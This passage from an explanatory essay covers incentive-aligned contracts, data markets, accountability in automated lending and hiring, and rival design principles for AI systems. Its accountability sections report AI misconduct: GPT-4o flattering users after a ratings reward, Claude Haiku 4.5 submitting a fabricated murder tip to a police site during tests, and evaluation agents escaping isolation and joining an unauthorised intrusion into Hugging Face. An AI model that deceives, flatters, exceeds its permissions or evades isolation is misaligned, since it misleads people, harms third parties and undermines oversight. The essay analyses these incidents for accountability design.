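Dividing the contract's condition by the trial cost *C* gives the condition for an e-value, so a contract is incentive-aligned if and only if every reward function on its menu, divided by *C*, is an e-value. In the drug example, where a useless drug has a 1 percent chance of passing, the e-value is 100 if the drug passes and 0 if it fails, so its average for a useless drug is exactly 1. Large e-values are strong evidence because useless products rarely produce them. As *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) explains, a useless product has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching an e-value of 100.

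The reward can vary with the strength of the result. The regulator could let the company earn $100 million after a fairly good result, which 5 percent of useless drugs achieve, and $500 million after an excellent one, which another 1 percent achieve. The company would still earn $10 million on average from a useless drug, which equals the cost of the trial.

Bates and colleagues also prove that incentive-aligned contracts, and no others, give the best worst-case result for a regulator who does not know how many products are useless. If nearly all products are useless, a contract that attracts them does more harm than good, while an incentive-aligned contract at worst attracts nobody.

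They applied the idea to three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process, with total trial costs of $50 million. The table shows a company's average profit from testing a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
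| Success in one trial, with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

These figures are a reason for caution about loosening standards for very profitable drugs, but they do not show that companies test placebos for profit. The agency uses judgement as well as thresholds. The calculation also leaves out the lawsuits and loss of reputation that a company might face for selling a useless drug.

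The bank could use a statistical contract when it buys a scoring model. Suppose a trial costs the vendor $20,000, passing it wins a contract worth $1 million, and 5 percent of worthless models pass. A vendor with a worthless model would make an average profit of $30,000. The bank can remove this profit by reducing the pass rate for worthless models to 2 percent or by charging $50,000 for the trial. The higher fee would also keep out a small vendor with a good model but little cash.

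This proposal comes closest to an engineering calculation of all those for aligning incentives. The bank needs to know only the cost, the prize and the pass rate for worthless models, not what any vendor believes or how many vendors are dishonest. If vendors dislike risk, those with worthless models will still stay away, but some with good models may too.

### The three-layer data market

Jordan's example of a credit platform that sells its customers' data suggests that users can get more privacy by shopping around. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a market mathematically, with less encouraging results for users.

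In their model, platforms decide whether to enter the market and how much random noise to add to the data they sell. The user decides which platforms to join. The platforms then set prices, and the buyer decides whose data to buy. In a simple case, one platform collects exactly the information the buyer wants. The user gains 0.5 from the service. If the platform adds noise with variance *v*, the buyer learns an amount 1/(2 + *v*), and the user's loss of privacy is *α* times that amount.

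Suppose *α* is 4. Without noise, the user would lose 2 to gain 0.5, so she would not join. With a noise variance of 6, the buyer learns 1/8 and the user loses 0.5, which equals her gain, so she joins. The platform has no reason to add more noise, because that would make the data less valuable. The user is therefore no better off than if the platform did not exist.

The platform gains 0.5 from providing the service and sells the data for, say, 0.8 times what the buyer learns. Fallah and colleagues call a platform low-cost if its gain from the service covers its costs without data sales, and high-cost if it does not. The table compares a low-cost platform, with costs of 0.40, and a high-cost one, with costs of 0.54, each alone in the market.

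| Rule | User's net gain | Profit of low-cost platform | Profit of high-cost platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation (noise variance of 6) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Required noise variance of 14 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Ban on selling data | 0.5 with the low-cost platform, 0 with the high-cost one | 0.10 | Leaves the market |

Banning the platform from selling data is best for the user if the platform can survive without the sales. If it can't, the user loses the service, and she would have been better off with a rule requiring the platform to add noise to the data it sells.

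More competition between platforms can help the buyer without helping users. Fallah and colleagues find that when users care enough about privacy and data are valuable enough for every platform to enter, a user's net gain is still zero, because each platform can reduce its noise until she is only just willing to share. The buyer gains because data from one platform make data from another less useful, so each platform can charge only for what its own data add. If data are worth little to the buyer, only low-cost platforms enter.

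Fallah and colleagues find that, in a market with both low-cost and high-cost platforms and valuable data, the best rule for users bans low-cost platforms from selling data and requires high-cost ones to add noise. They cite a study that found the number of new apps fell by half after the European Union's data-protection law took effect. This fits their prediction that privacy rules can drive out services, though it does not test the rest of the model. The model also assumes a single representative user who knows how much noise each platform adds, but a real user would need an auditor to tell her.

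### What designers reward

So far the designer has set incentives for other people, but the bank's managers and staff also respond to incentives. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why rewarding one task can harm another. If an employee divides her time between a task her employer can measure and one it cannot, a bonus for the measured task means she gives up potential pay when she spends time on the other.

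Suppose a loan officer works 40 hours a week and needs half an hour to decide on an application and another half-hour to check its documents. She can decide 40 applications with checks or 80 without. The bank gains 1 unit from each decision but loses 20 whenever a decision is based on a false document, which happens in a tenth of unchecked files and, for simplicity, never in checked ones. If she checks everything, the bank gains 40 units a week. If the bank pays her a bonus for each decision, she may stop checking, and the bank then loses 8 × 20 − 80 = 80 units a week. A fixed salary would be better for the bank if she takes some care without being paid extra for it. The bank could also have a different officer, with no speed target, check the documents.

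If the bank wants to keep the bonus, it has to make checking measurable. Suppose the bonus is 1 unit per decision and a supervisor inspects a random 5 percent of files. An officer who skips one check saves half an hour, which she can use to decide another file without checking it. She gains 1 unit but has two unchecked files, each with a 5 percent chance of inspection. A penalty of more than 10 units for each unchecked file the supervisor finds would make her expected loss greater than her gain.

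An AI company can create the same problem when it trains a model. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The case shows how a company's choice of what to measure can distort a model's goals, but OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Careful field evidence remains scarce, and Rosenfeld and Xu describe research on strategic behaviour in machine learning as still mostly theoretical.

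### Objections and replies

Mechanisms that rely on what people will pay can select people for being rich rather than qualified. Suppose half of the bank's applicants are poorer and have to spend 2 units instead of 1 to gain ten points, so they will pay for at most 15 points. No single cutoff is then right for both groups. With a cutoff of 630, the bank refuses poorer applicants with honest scores between 600 and 615 and accepts richer ones with the same scores. If it lowers the cutoff to 615, it accepts every qualified applicant, but also richer applicants with honest scores as low as 585.

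Groups can also start from different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cutoff to deter gaming would therefore increase the burden on creditworthy Black applicants more than on creditworthy white applicants. The researchers assumed how hard it is to gain each extra point, so their results show which group would bear the larger burden but not how much larger it would be.

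Welfare economists reply that a designer can give some people's gains and losses more weight. She then maximises the average of *w*(*x*)*u*(*x*), where *u*(*x*) is what person *x* gains and *w*(*x*) is that person's weight. The weights can change the answer. Moving the bank's cutoff from 600 to 615 saved the bank 50 units and left qualified applicants 37.5 units worse off. If their losses count double, the move is no longer worthwhile. Rosenfeld and Xu stress that any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a value judgement.

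This is a good answer to the charge that economists must ignore inequality, but weights cannot supply missing information. A reliable borrower who has no money for a deposit has to choose the fee of 10 units, so the bank will mistake her for a bad risk. To learn that she is reliable, the bank would need to offer an option she can afford, such as a small first loan that grows as she repays it.

Unstable preferences are a harder problem, because a mechanism designer normally takes people's wants as given. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that companies adapt products such as junk food and social media to exploit people's biases, so an exchange that should benefit both sides leaves the consumer worse off. Chatbots could make this worse, since companies can design them to encourage emotional dependence.

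The data market shows what can go wrong. Suppose the user's *α* is really 4, but the platform's design leads her to act as if it were 2. A noise variance of only 2 is then enough to persuade her to join. The buyer learns 1/4, so she loses 1 unit of privacy for a service worth 0.5. An economist could reply that the regulator should protect her without relying on her choices, because the required noise variance of 14 would still leave her with a gain of 0.25.

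That reply works if she has made a mistake and 4 is the right figure. But if years of using the platform have really made her care less about privacy, the regulator has to choose between serving her earlier preferences and her current ones. The model provides no basis for this choice, because it uses *α* to define what is good for her.

Some people also refuse to trade off certain values at all. A patient may think it wrong for a hospital to sell her records, however much noise it adds and whatever she gets in return. Giving her a very large *α* would misrepresent her view, because under the model some amount of noise would still make her agree.

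Economists can treat such a refusal as a constraint and look for the best mechanism that respects it. For this kind of reason, they have designed systems that work without prices, such as those that match kidney donors with patients and new doctors with hospitals. They can also calculate how much people lose under a constraint. In the data market, banning sales by the high-cost platform leaves the user with nothing, while a noise requirement would give her 0.25. Someone who objects to selling medical records can accept that figure and still support the ban, much as people support laws against selling votes without first asking how much a vote would sell for.

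## Accountability

A contract can attach rewards and penalties only to outcomes its designer foresaw. Nobody at the bank foresaw that the new data feed would count dormant store cards as debts, so no bonus or penalty applied when the bank began refusing good customers because of those cards. A refused customer can still ask for the reason, and accountability concerns whether anyone has to give her one.

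In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a manager or journalist, or a body, such as a court or audit office. Bovens, who was writing about European institutions, complains that the word in ordinary political use resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to check whether a given official answers to anyone.

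On this definition, the consequences only have to be possible. They can be informal, such as public criticism, and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman who cannot fine the bank may still publish a finding that leads the regulator to fine it. Accountability looks back at what the actor has done. If the bank consulted its customers before installing the new feed, Bovens would class that as participation rather than accountability. He adds that the prospect of having to explain oneself can prevent mistakes.

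*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The bank needs several sets of answers. A loan officer is accountable to her manager for the cases she decides, and the managers are accountable to the regulator for the automatic refusals. The bank may be accountable to an applicant only if the applicant complains.

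### Four things that people confuse with accountability

A bank is transparent if outsiders can see how it decides. Its decisions are traceable if someone can later reconstruct how each was made, including the data, model version and people involved. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if it was her job to prevent it or if her faulty action caused it. A party is legally liable if a court can make it pay for the harm.

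Suppose the feed records three debts for a reliable applicant, two of them dormant store cards, and the software rejects her application. The bank could have accountability, or any one of these other properties, without having the others.

| The only property present | What happens after the refusal |
|---|---|
| Transparency | The bank has published its formula and cut-offs, but it kept no record of her data, nobody had the job of checking the feed, and nobody has to answer her letters or compensate her |
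| Traceability | The bank stores everything behind the refusal in a file that no outsider may see and no employee has to explain |
| Responsibility | A manager had the job of checking the feed and forgot, but no record connects him with the refusal and nobody can question him |
| Legal liability | She proves with her own papers that the debt count was wrong, and the bank has to pay her whoever was at fault, but it explains nothing |
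| Accountability | An ombudsman questions the new head of lending in private and can report her to the board, although she joined after the refusal, the records are gone and no law entitles the applicant to money |

Accountability achieves little in the last case, because the ombudsman can learn almost nothing about what happened. Bovens calls open information a very important prerequisite for accountability but says it is not sufficient, because transparency does not require any particular forum to examine what the actor discloses. For example, the bank could publish 200 pages about its model without anyone being responsible for reading them.

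### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that, as organisations handed more work to computers, it was becoming harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. She described four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues ask how machine learning has changed those barriers.

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that none of them is clearly to blame. At the bank, a supplier built the data feed, engineers connected it, analysts had fitted the model to older records, and managers had chosen to automatically refuse anyone with a high score. Each could truthfully say that their own part worked. Machine learning involves even more people, because developers often build on models that other companies trained for general purposes. Cooper and colleagues still consider it technically possible to trace such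 harms, and suggest auditing each stage of development instead of only the finished system.

Developers can also excuse an error as a bug, on the grounds that all software has bugs. Now that AI can prove that some programs never crash from a memory error, a company has less reason to call such a crash unavoidable. But machine learning also provides new excuses, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. If it misses a tumour, its makers can say they expected errors in 6 percent of cases, and if its accuracy is much lower than 94 percent, they can call the shortfall a bug.

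People can blame the computer because it is often a cause of the harm. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a shooting. People decide how much error to accept, even though an error rate may look like a fact about the model. Someone decided that 94 percent accuracy was good enough, just as the bank's managers decided to refuse everyone who scored above 20 percent. Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from the people who build and use them.

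Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products while using licences and terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Some also refuse independent audits, claiming that their models are trade secrets.

Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms that many people contribute to. Under strict liability, the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody proves that it did anything wrong. The refused applicant would not have to work out whether the supplier, the engineers or the managers were at fault. But she would still have to show that the bank had harmed her, and nobody can observe whether she would have repaid. A more workable rule might make the bank liable for refusing someone because of a wrong record. She could prove that the record was wrong with a letter from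 the store. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether a dormant card counts as a wrong record.

### The moral crumple zone

Cooper and colleagues add that a company can scapegoat the human user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described a similar pattern, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

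On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control. It had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one.

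Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

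Vasquez bore some responsibility for the crash, because watching the road was her job. But Uber had designed that job so that one person had to stay alert for hours while she rarely had to intervene. It had also removed the colleague who might have noticed her using her phone. Uber faced some accountability, since the NTSB questioned it and published its failings, and it paid compensation in a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. But only Vasquez, the person closest to the crash, received a criminal punishment.

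### Whether a human reviewer supplies accountability

Organisations often answer concerns about automated decisions by pointing to a human reviewer. This assumes that the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes and can fairly be held accountable for those she misses.

Experiments give reasons to doubt the first assumption. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced about 45 percent. Expertise therefore protects only partly against wrong suggestions. The figures do not measure how often doctors make such mistakes at work, because the experimenters planted the wrong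 suggestions.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) ran online experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice to predict whether defendants would offend or miss court and whether borrowers would repay. The participants, who were not professional judges or lenders, could not reliably judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were, so they did not know when to rely on it. Unlike the radiologists, who deferred too much to their tool, judges in Kentucky overrode their tool's default most of the time, though this may not have been a mistake. A rule that requires a human decision therefore does not determine whether the human will defer too much or too little.

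At the bank, a reviewer's usefulness depends mainly on what she can see. Suppose an officer must confirm every refusal. If her screen shows a score of 30 percent and three open debts, she has no reason to object, because the screen repeats the feed's error. She could notice the store cards by reading the applicant's documents, but that takes half an hour. The bank now refuses 460 applicants a month, so reading every file would take 230 hours, more than one full-time officer can work. If the bank assigns one officer anyway and blames her for the cases she misses, it makes her a moral crumple zone.

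The bank could test the reviewer by adding files with known errors to her queue. If she catches 4 of 20, the managers cannot honestly tell the regulator that human review prevents wrongful refusals. They can give her more time or better information, or stop relying on her.

Medical imaging software often advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies committee considers this approach generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, where developers are supposed to show that a system complies before deploying it, without counting on a person to step in. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems are safe enough before wide use, so that regulators rely less on investigating accidents afterwards. Kroll and colleagues also warn that many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers and the people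 who use the tools.

### Design requirements

A designer cannot create a court or a regulator, but she can make sure the bank is able to answer one. She would need to provide records, named owners, a route of appeal and a way to stop the system.

For each decision, the record should include the applicant's data, the versions of the feed and model the bank used, the score, the cut-off and anything an officer changed. The feed version is easy to leave out, but without it analysts could not separate refusals before the change from those after it, and might never connect the store cards with the new supplier.

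Naming owners reduces the problem of many hands, provided that the connections between components have owners too. Even if the supplier owns the feed and the analysts own the model, nobody may be responsible for checking whether "open debts" means the same thing in both.

An appeal helps the applicant and gives the bank feedback about its refusals, which repayment records cannot provide. The new feed causes 190 extra refusals a month, all of reliable people with dormant store cards. If one in ten of them appeals, the bank receives 19 appeals a month about such cards, or four or five in the first week, compared with almost none before the change. If staff log the reason for each appeal and send the totals to the person responsible for the debt count, she could discover the fault within a week or two. But if each appeal goes to a different officer, who corrects only that file, only the 19 people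 who appeal each month get their loans, leaving 171 reliable applicants without one.

Applicants can appeal usefully only if they know why the bank refused them. A letter that says "you did not meet our criteria" gives an applicant nothing to dispute, while "you have three open debts" lets her reply that two of them are credit cards she doesn't use. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons.

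Anyone with the authority to stop the system must also be able to stop it in practice. A drill would show whether an order to halt automatic refusals also reaches the separate copy of the software on the bank's website, and how long refusals continue after the order.

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these requirements into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Developers must build such systems to log events automatically and to allow effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that people tend to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months,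 which would be short for a dispute about a five-year loan, though banks keep their logs under the rules of financial law. People seriously affected by a decision can, in many cases, ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

These duties do not yet apply, so there is no evidence about how well they work. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

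### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, does provide evidence. It covers software that plays a large part in choosing people for jobs or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the software is being used. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but the city's law sets no minimum.

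In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to half an hour per employer searching for the required documents, as a job-seeker might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit and had found 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

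These low numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so two of them could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law, is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance."

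Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers with bad results had a reason to hide them. Some auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. Suppose an employer that hides its audit has a 5 percent chance of paying the full year's fine, and publishing would add a 1 percent chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit. The expected loss is then about $27,000 from hiding the audit and $50,000 from publishing it.

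The law also leaves auditors much discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules do not specify how an auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer may also leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission. Under similar rules, the bank could leave out the months after it changed its feed.

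The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. The department had identified one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

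By Bovens's definition, Local Law 144 creates little accountability. Employers have to publish figures but not justify them, candidates cannot sue under the law, and the law itself attaches no consequence to a bad ratio. The results are therefore good evidence that disclosure achieves little when nobody examines it properly, but they don't show what stronger accountability would achieve. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

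The department agreed to make most of the changes the Comptroller recommended. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the department's new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. In October 2026 the department also proposed a rule against blaming the computer, under which companies could not avoid liability for breaking the city's consumer-protection laws by claiming that their technology caused the violation. The Comptroller could test whether the larger staff makes a difference by repeating the comparison on a new set of bias audits.

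### A false tip in Philadelphia

An AI agent can act without anyone at the company that runs it knowing what it has done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators.

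Responsibility for the false tip is fairly easy to assign because Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions and ran the test. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. If the bank's agent ran on a vendor's model and did something similar, the vendor could blame the bank's instructions and the bank could blame the model. The agent could produce an explanation if asked, but that would not settle the dispute, and only people at the two companies could decide whether to retrain it, restrict it or tell the people it had affected.

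Anthropic answered to the police in a meeting on 8 October and to the White House in a briefing. It also published a report, in which it called the real-world impact of this and similar incidents minimal. The police replied that their safeguards had limited the impact but did not make the incident less serious. The victim's family also has a strong claim to an explanation, but the police did not reveal which murder the tip concerned.

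Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that US officials said on 9 October that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents. But a notification deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the last nine of the 81 days between the tip and Anthropic's notification to the police.

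To shorten the other 72, a company has to look for incidents where they are likely to occur. Suppose the bank's agent sends one false statement a month to an employer or another lender, and staff read a random 1 percent of the agent's messages. They would take 100 months on average to find a false one. If the agent sends 200 messages a month to outsiders, staff could read all of them in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each, and have a good chance of finding the false statement within weeks. The agent should also identify itself and the bank in every message. In Philadelphia it left the optional name and contact fields blank, so a suspicious officer would not have known whom to ask.

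The police learned where the tip had come from only because Anthropic told them. Penalties can discourage such disclosure when hidden incidents are unlikely to be discovered. Suppose a hidden incident has a 2 percent chance of being discovered and would then cost the company $5 million. Hiding it has an expected cost of $100,000, so a company that cares only about money will report it only if reporting costs less. Regulators who want to hear about incidents may need to treat prompt reports leniently and save heavy penalties for concealment.

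### An engineering property or a political relation

Two banks could have identical software, records and staff but operate in different countries. In one country, a regulator inspects refused applications and can fine the bank. In the other, nobody outside the bank has the right to ask about them. Only the first bank is accountable to an outsider, so this kind of accountability cannot be a property of the software, or even of the bank.

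A systems engineer could reply that the boundary is too narrow. The bank's control structure already includes the regulator, so she could treat accountability as a feedback loop in which the bank reports, the regulator judges the report, and the bank changes its conduct. This is useful for finding faults. In New York, it would have drawn attention to the hotline, which had to carry complaints to the department, and a few test calls would have shown that it did not.

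But an engineer cannot tell from the diagram who ought to be in the loop. One bank might answer promptly and fully to its shareholders for lost profits but to nobody for wrongful refusals, while another also answers to refused applicants. Both loops might work perfectly, and no calculation shows which one a bank owes the public. Cooper and colleagues say accountability depends on social, legal and political structures to make the forum's power legitimate.

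However, engineers can build and test an institution's ability to answer for its decisions. An inspector could choose 100 refusals at random and count how many the bank can reconstruct. She could also plant a false debt count in a test copy of the system and time how long it takes to reach someone with the power to act. A bank would have to pass these tests to give a proper account of itself under any law, and passing would be enough if someone with authority asked for that account.

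Even then, the bank and its customers might disagree about the store cards. The bank could argue that a dormant card is a risk because its owner could borrow on it tomorrow. The customer could reply that she has not used hers in six years. Good records would show how the bank counted the cards, and repayment data might show how much they matter on average. But a regulator, a court or a legislature must decide whether the bank may refuse her because of them.

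## Rival lists of core notions

A regulator investigating the dormant store cards could call the fault an uncontrolled hazard, a distribution shift or a failure to answer refused customers. If some of these notions follow from others, a designer could work with a shorter list.

Several core notions follow from expected loss. A failure rate is an expected loss in which each failure counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Robustness is the worst expected loss over a set of conditions, and feedback makes those conditions depend on the model. When people change their data on purpose, the designer can work out that dependence from what those people want and how much money or effort each change takes. But somebody first has to decide what counts as a loss, and safety analysis starts with that decision. Accountability does not follow from losses, because two banks with identical losses can answer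 to different people.

A notion derived from others can still be useful, as stress is to bridge designers. To belong on the list, a notion therefore has to be general, measurable, informative for a designer and separable from other notions. Reliability, for example, is easier to separate than safety.

### Welfare

Rosenfeld and Xu want machine-learning researchers to adopt social welfare, the overall benefit to the people a system affects, as a fourth core principle. The existing three are optimisation (finding the best model of a given kind), generalisation (doing well on new cases) and expressivity (the range of patterns a kind of model can represent). A designer would have to state what is scarce, who gets it, what people want and can do, how predictions lead to decisions, and whose gains count most.

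Their best argument is that accuracy is already a welfare measure that gives every correct prediction the same value. With the clerks' records, the bank decides 895 of every 1,000 applications correctly. If it approved everybody, it would get 950 right, because only 50 applicants would default. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore stop refusing people. If a bad loan counts as a loss of 10 units and a wrongful refusal as a loss of 1, approving everybody would raise the bank's loss from 195 units to 500.

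An auditor can also infer the bank's values from its decisions. The bank automatically refuses applicants whose chance of default is above 20 percent, which makes sense only if a bad loan costs at least 4 times as much as a wrongful refusal. It automatically approves those below 5 percent, which makes sense only if a bad loan costs at most 19 times as much. The managers may never have discussed this ratio, but the auditor can ask them to defend it.

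The choice of welfare function matters as much as the measurements. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of town and country customers. Lending rule A gives town customers an average gain of 10 units and country customers 2, while rule B gives them 6 and 5. Rule A has the higher average (6 against 5.5), but rule B is better for the worse-off group and has the higher geometric mean (5.5 against 4.5). Rosenfeld and Xu leave the choice to a "social planner", who may be a real or imaginary authority. They concede that even estimating welfare is far from trivial, and that most studies combine real data with simulated behaviour.

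### The Social Responsibility Stack

Basir bases the Social Responsibility Stack on control theory, which engineers use to keep a system within set limits. The Stack has six layers, from the choice of values, through safeguards and monitoring, to a governance board that can change the limits or restore an earlier model. To make a value checkable, a designer breaks it into parts, picks an indicator for each part, and sets a limit and a response to any breach. The response should be the smallest one that brings the system back within its limits. For fairness in lending, one limit is on the gap between two groups' rates of wrongful refusal.

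Basir's sample scorecard requires fairness drift of at most 0.05, autonomy of at least 0.80, explanations rated at least 4 out of 5 for clarity, and no increase in users' mental effort. An inspector could check all four, but a good score might mean little, as the bank's new data feed shows. Fairness drift measures how far the model's predictions for a group have moved from an earlier baseline, given the same recorded data. The model still returns 30 percent for anyone with three recorded debts, so its fairness drift is zero even though wrongful refusals double. A bank that had always been unfair would also score zero. Basir permits other measures, and comparing predicted with actual defaults would reveal the fault if the bank lent to some people it would otherwise refuse.

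The autonomy score has a different problem, because Basir defines it twice. One formula gives the share of users' actions that are neither forced nor irreversible, and the other gives the share of decisions that automation does not make alone. To reach 0.80 on the second, the bank's staff would have to review 1,600 applications a month, which would take 800 hours at half an hour each. But Basir's wording may also count decisions that applicants can contest, in which case the bank could reach 0.80 by printing a telephone number for appeals on its letters. Basir calls the scorecard illustrative and leaves trials in real institutions to future work.

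### Seven principles for institutions of AI agents

Welfare and the Stack are mostly about systems that make decisions about people. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) is about AI agents that deal with one another. In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation and meant them to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for information about the evaluation. Testing the agents one at a time could not have measured what they did together.

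Törnberg draws seven principles from research on human institutions and illustrates them with scientific publishing. The table applies them to a bank whose agents read files, check one another's work and hear appeals.

| Principle | A rule the bank could check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | An agent must check one file for each file it submits for checking | Agents approve one another's work without examining it |
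| Accountable authority | Every decision has recorded reasons, and an independent reviewer can reverse it | Agents with good records gain all the authority |
| Separate functions | The agent that verifies documents does not decide on the loan | Information gets lost between them |
| Independent perspectives | Two agents built on different models record their judgements before comparing them | Both models learned the same error |
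| Criticism and correction | When someone corrects a debt count, the bank reopens every decision that used it | Trivial challenges swamp the reviewers |
| Human direction | Managers set the acceptable losses, and agents choose how to stay within them | Agents pursue the target and neglect everything else |
| Learning and adaptation | The bank compares different rules and revises them | Agents develop habits that get round the rules |

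A designer can build from these rules, and an inspector can use the resulting records to count, for example, how often independent judgements differ. But the rules set no limit on how much disagreement is acceptable. Törnberg cautions that principles from human institutions may not work for agents and proposes experiments to find out. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that applies five of the principles, and so has a stake in the approach.

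The next table sets these lists beside two earlier ones.

| List | What it adds | What it omits | What a designer can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's three styles of thinking | A reason to combine computing, statistics and economics | A specific quantity to design for | Nothing until an expert chooses a quantity |
| Rabanser and colleagues' reliability framework | Consistency and predictability, separate from accuracy | The institution around the agent | Twelve scores from repeated tests |
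| Rosenfeld and Xu's welfare principle | A common scale for different people's gains and losses | Who may choose the weights | Gains and losses, once someone has chosen the units |
| Basir's Stack | Limits with alarms and responses | A model of what people gain by cheating | Drift, human involvement, clarity and mental effort |
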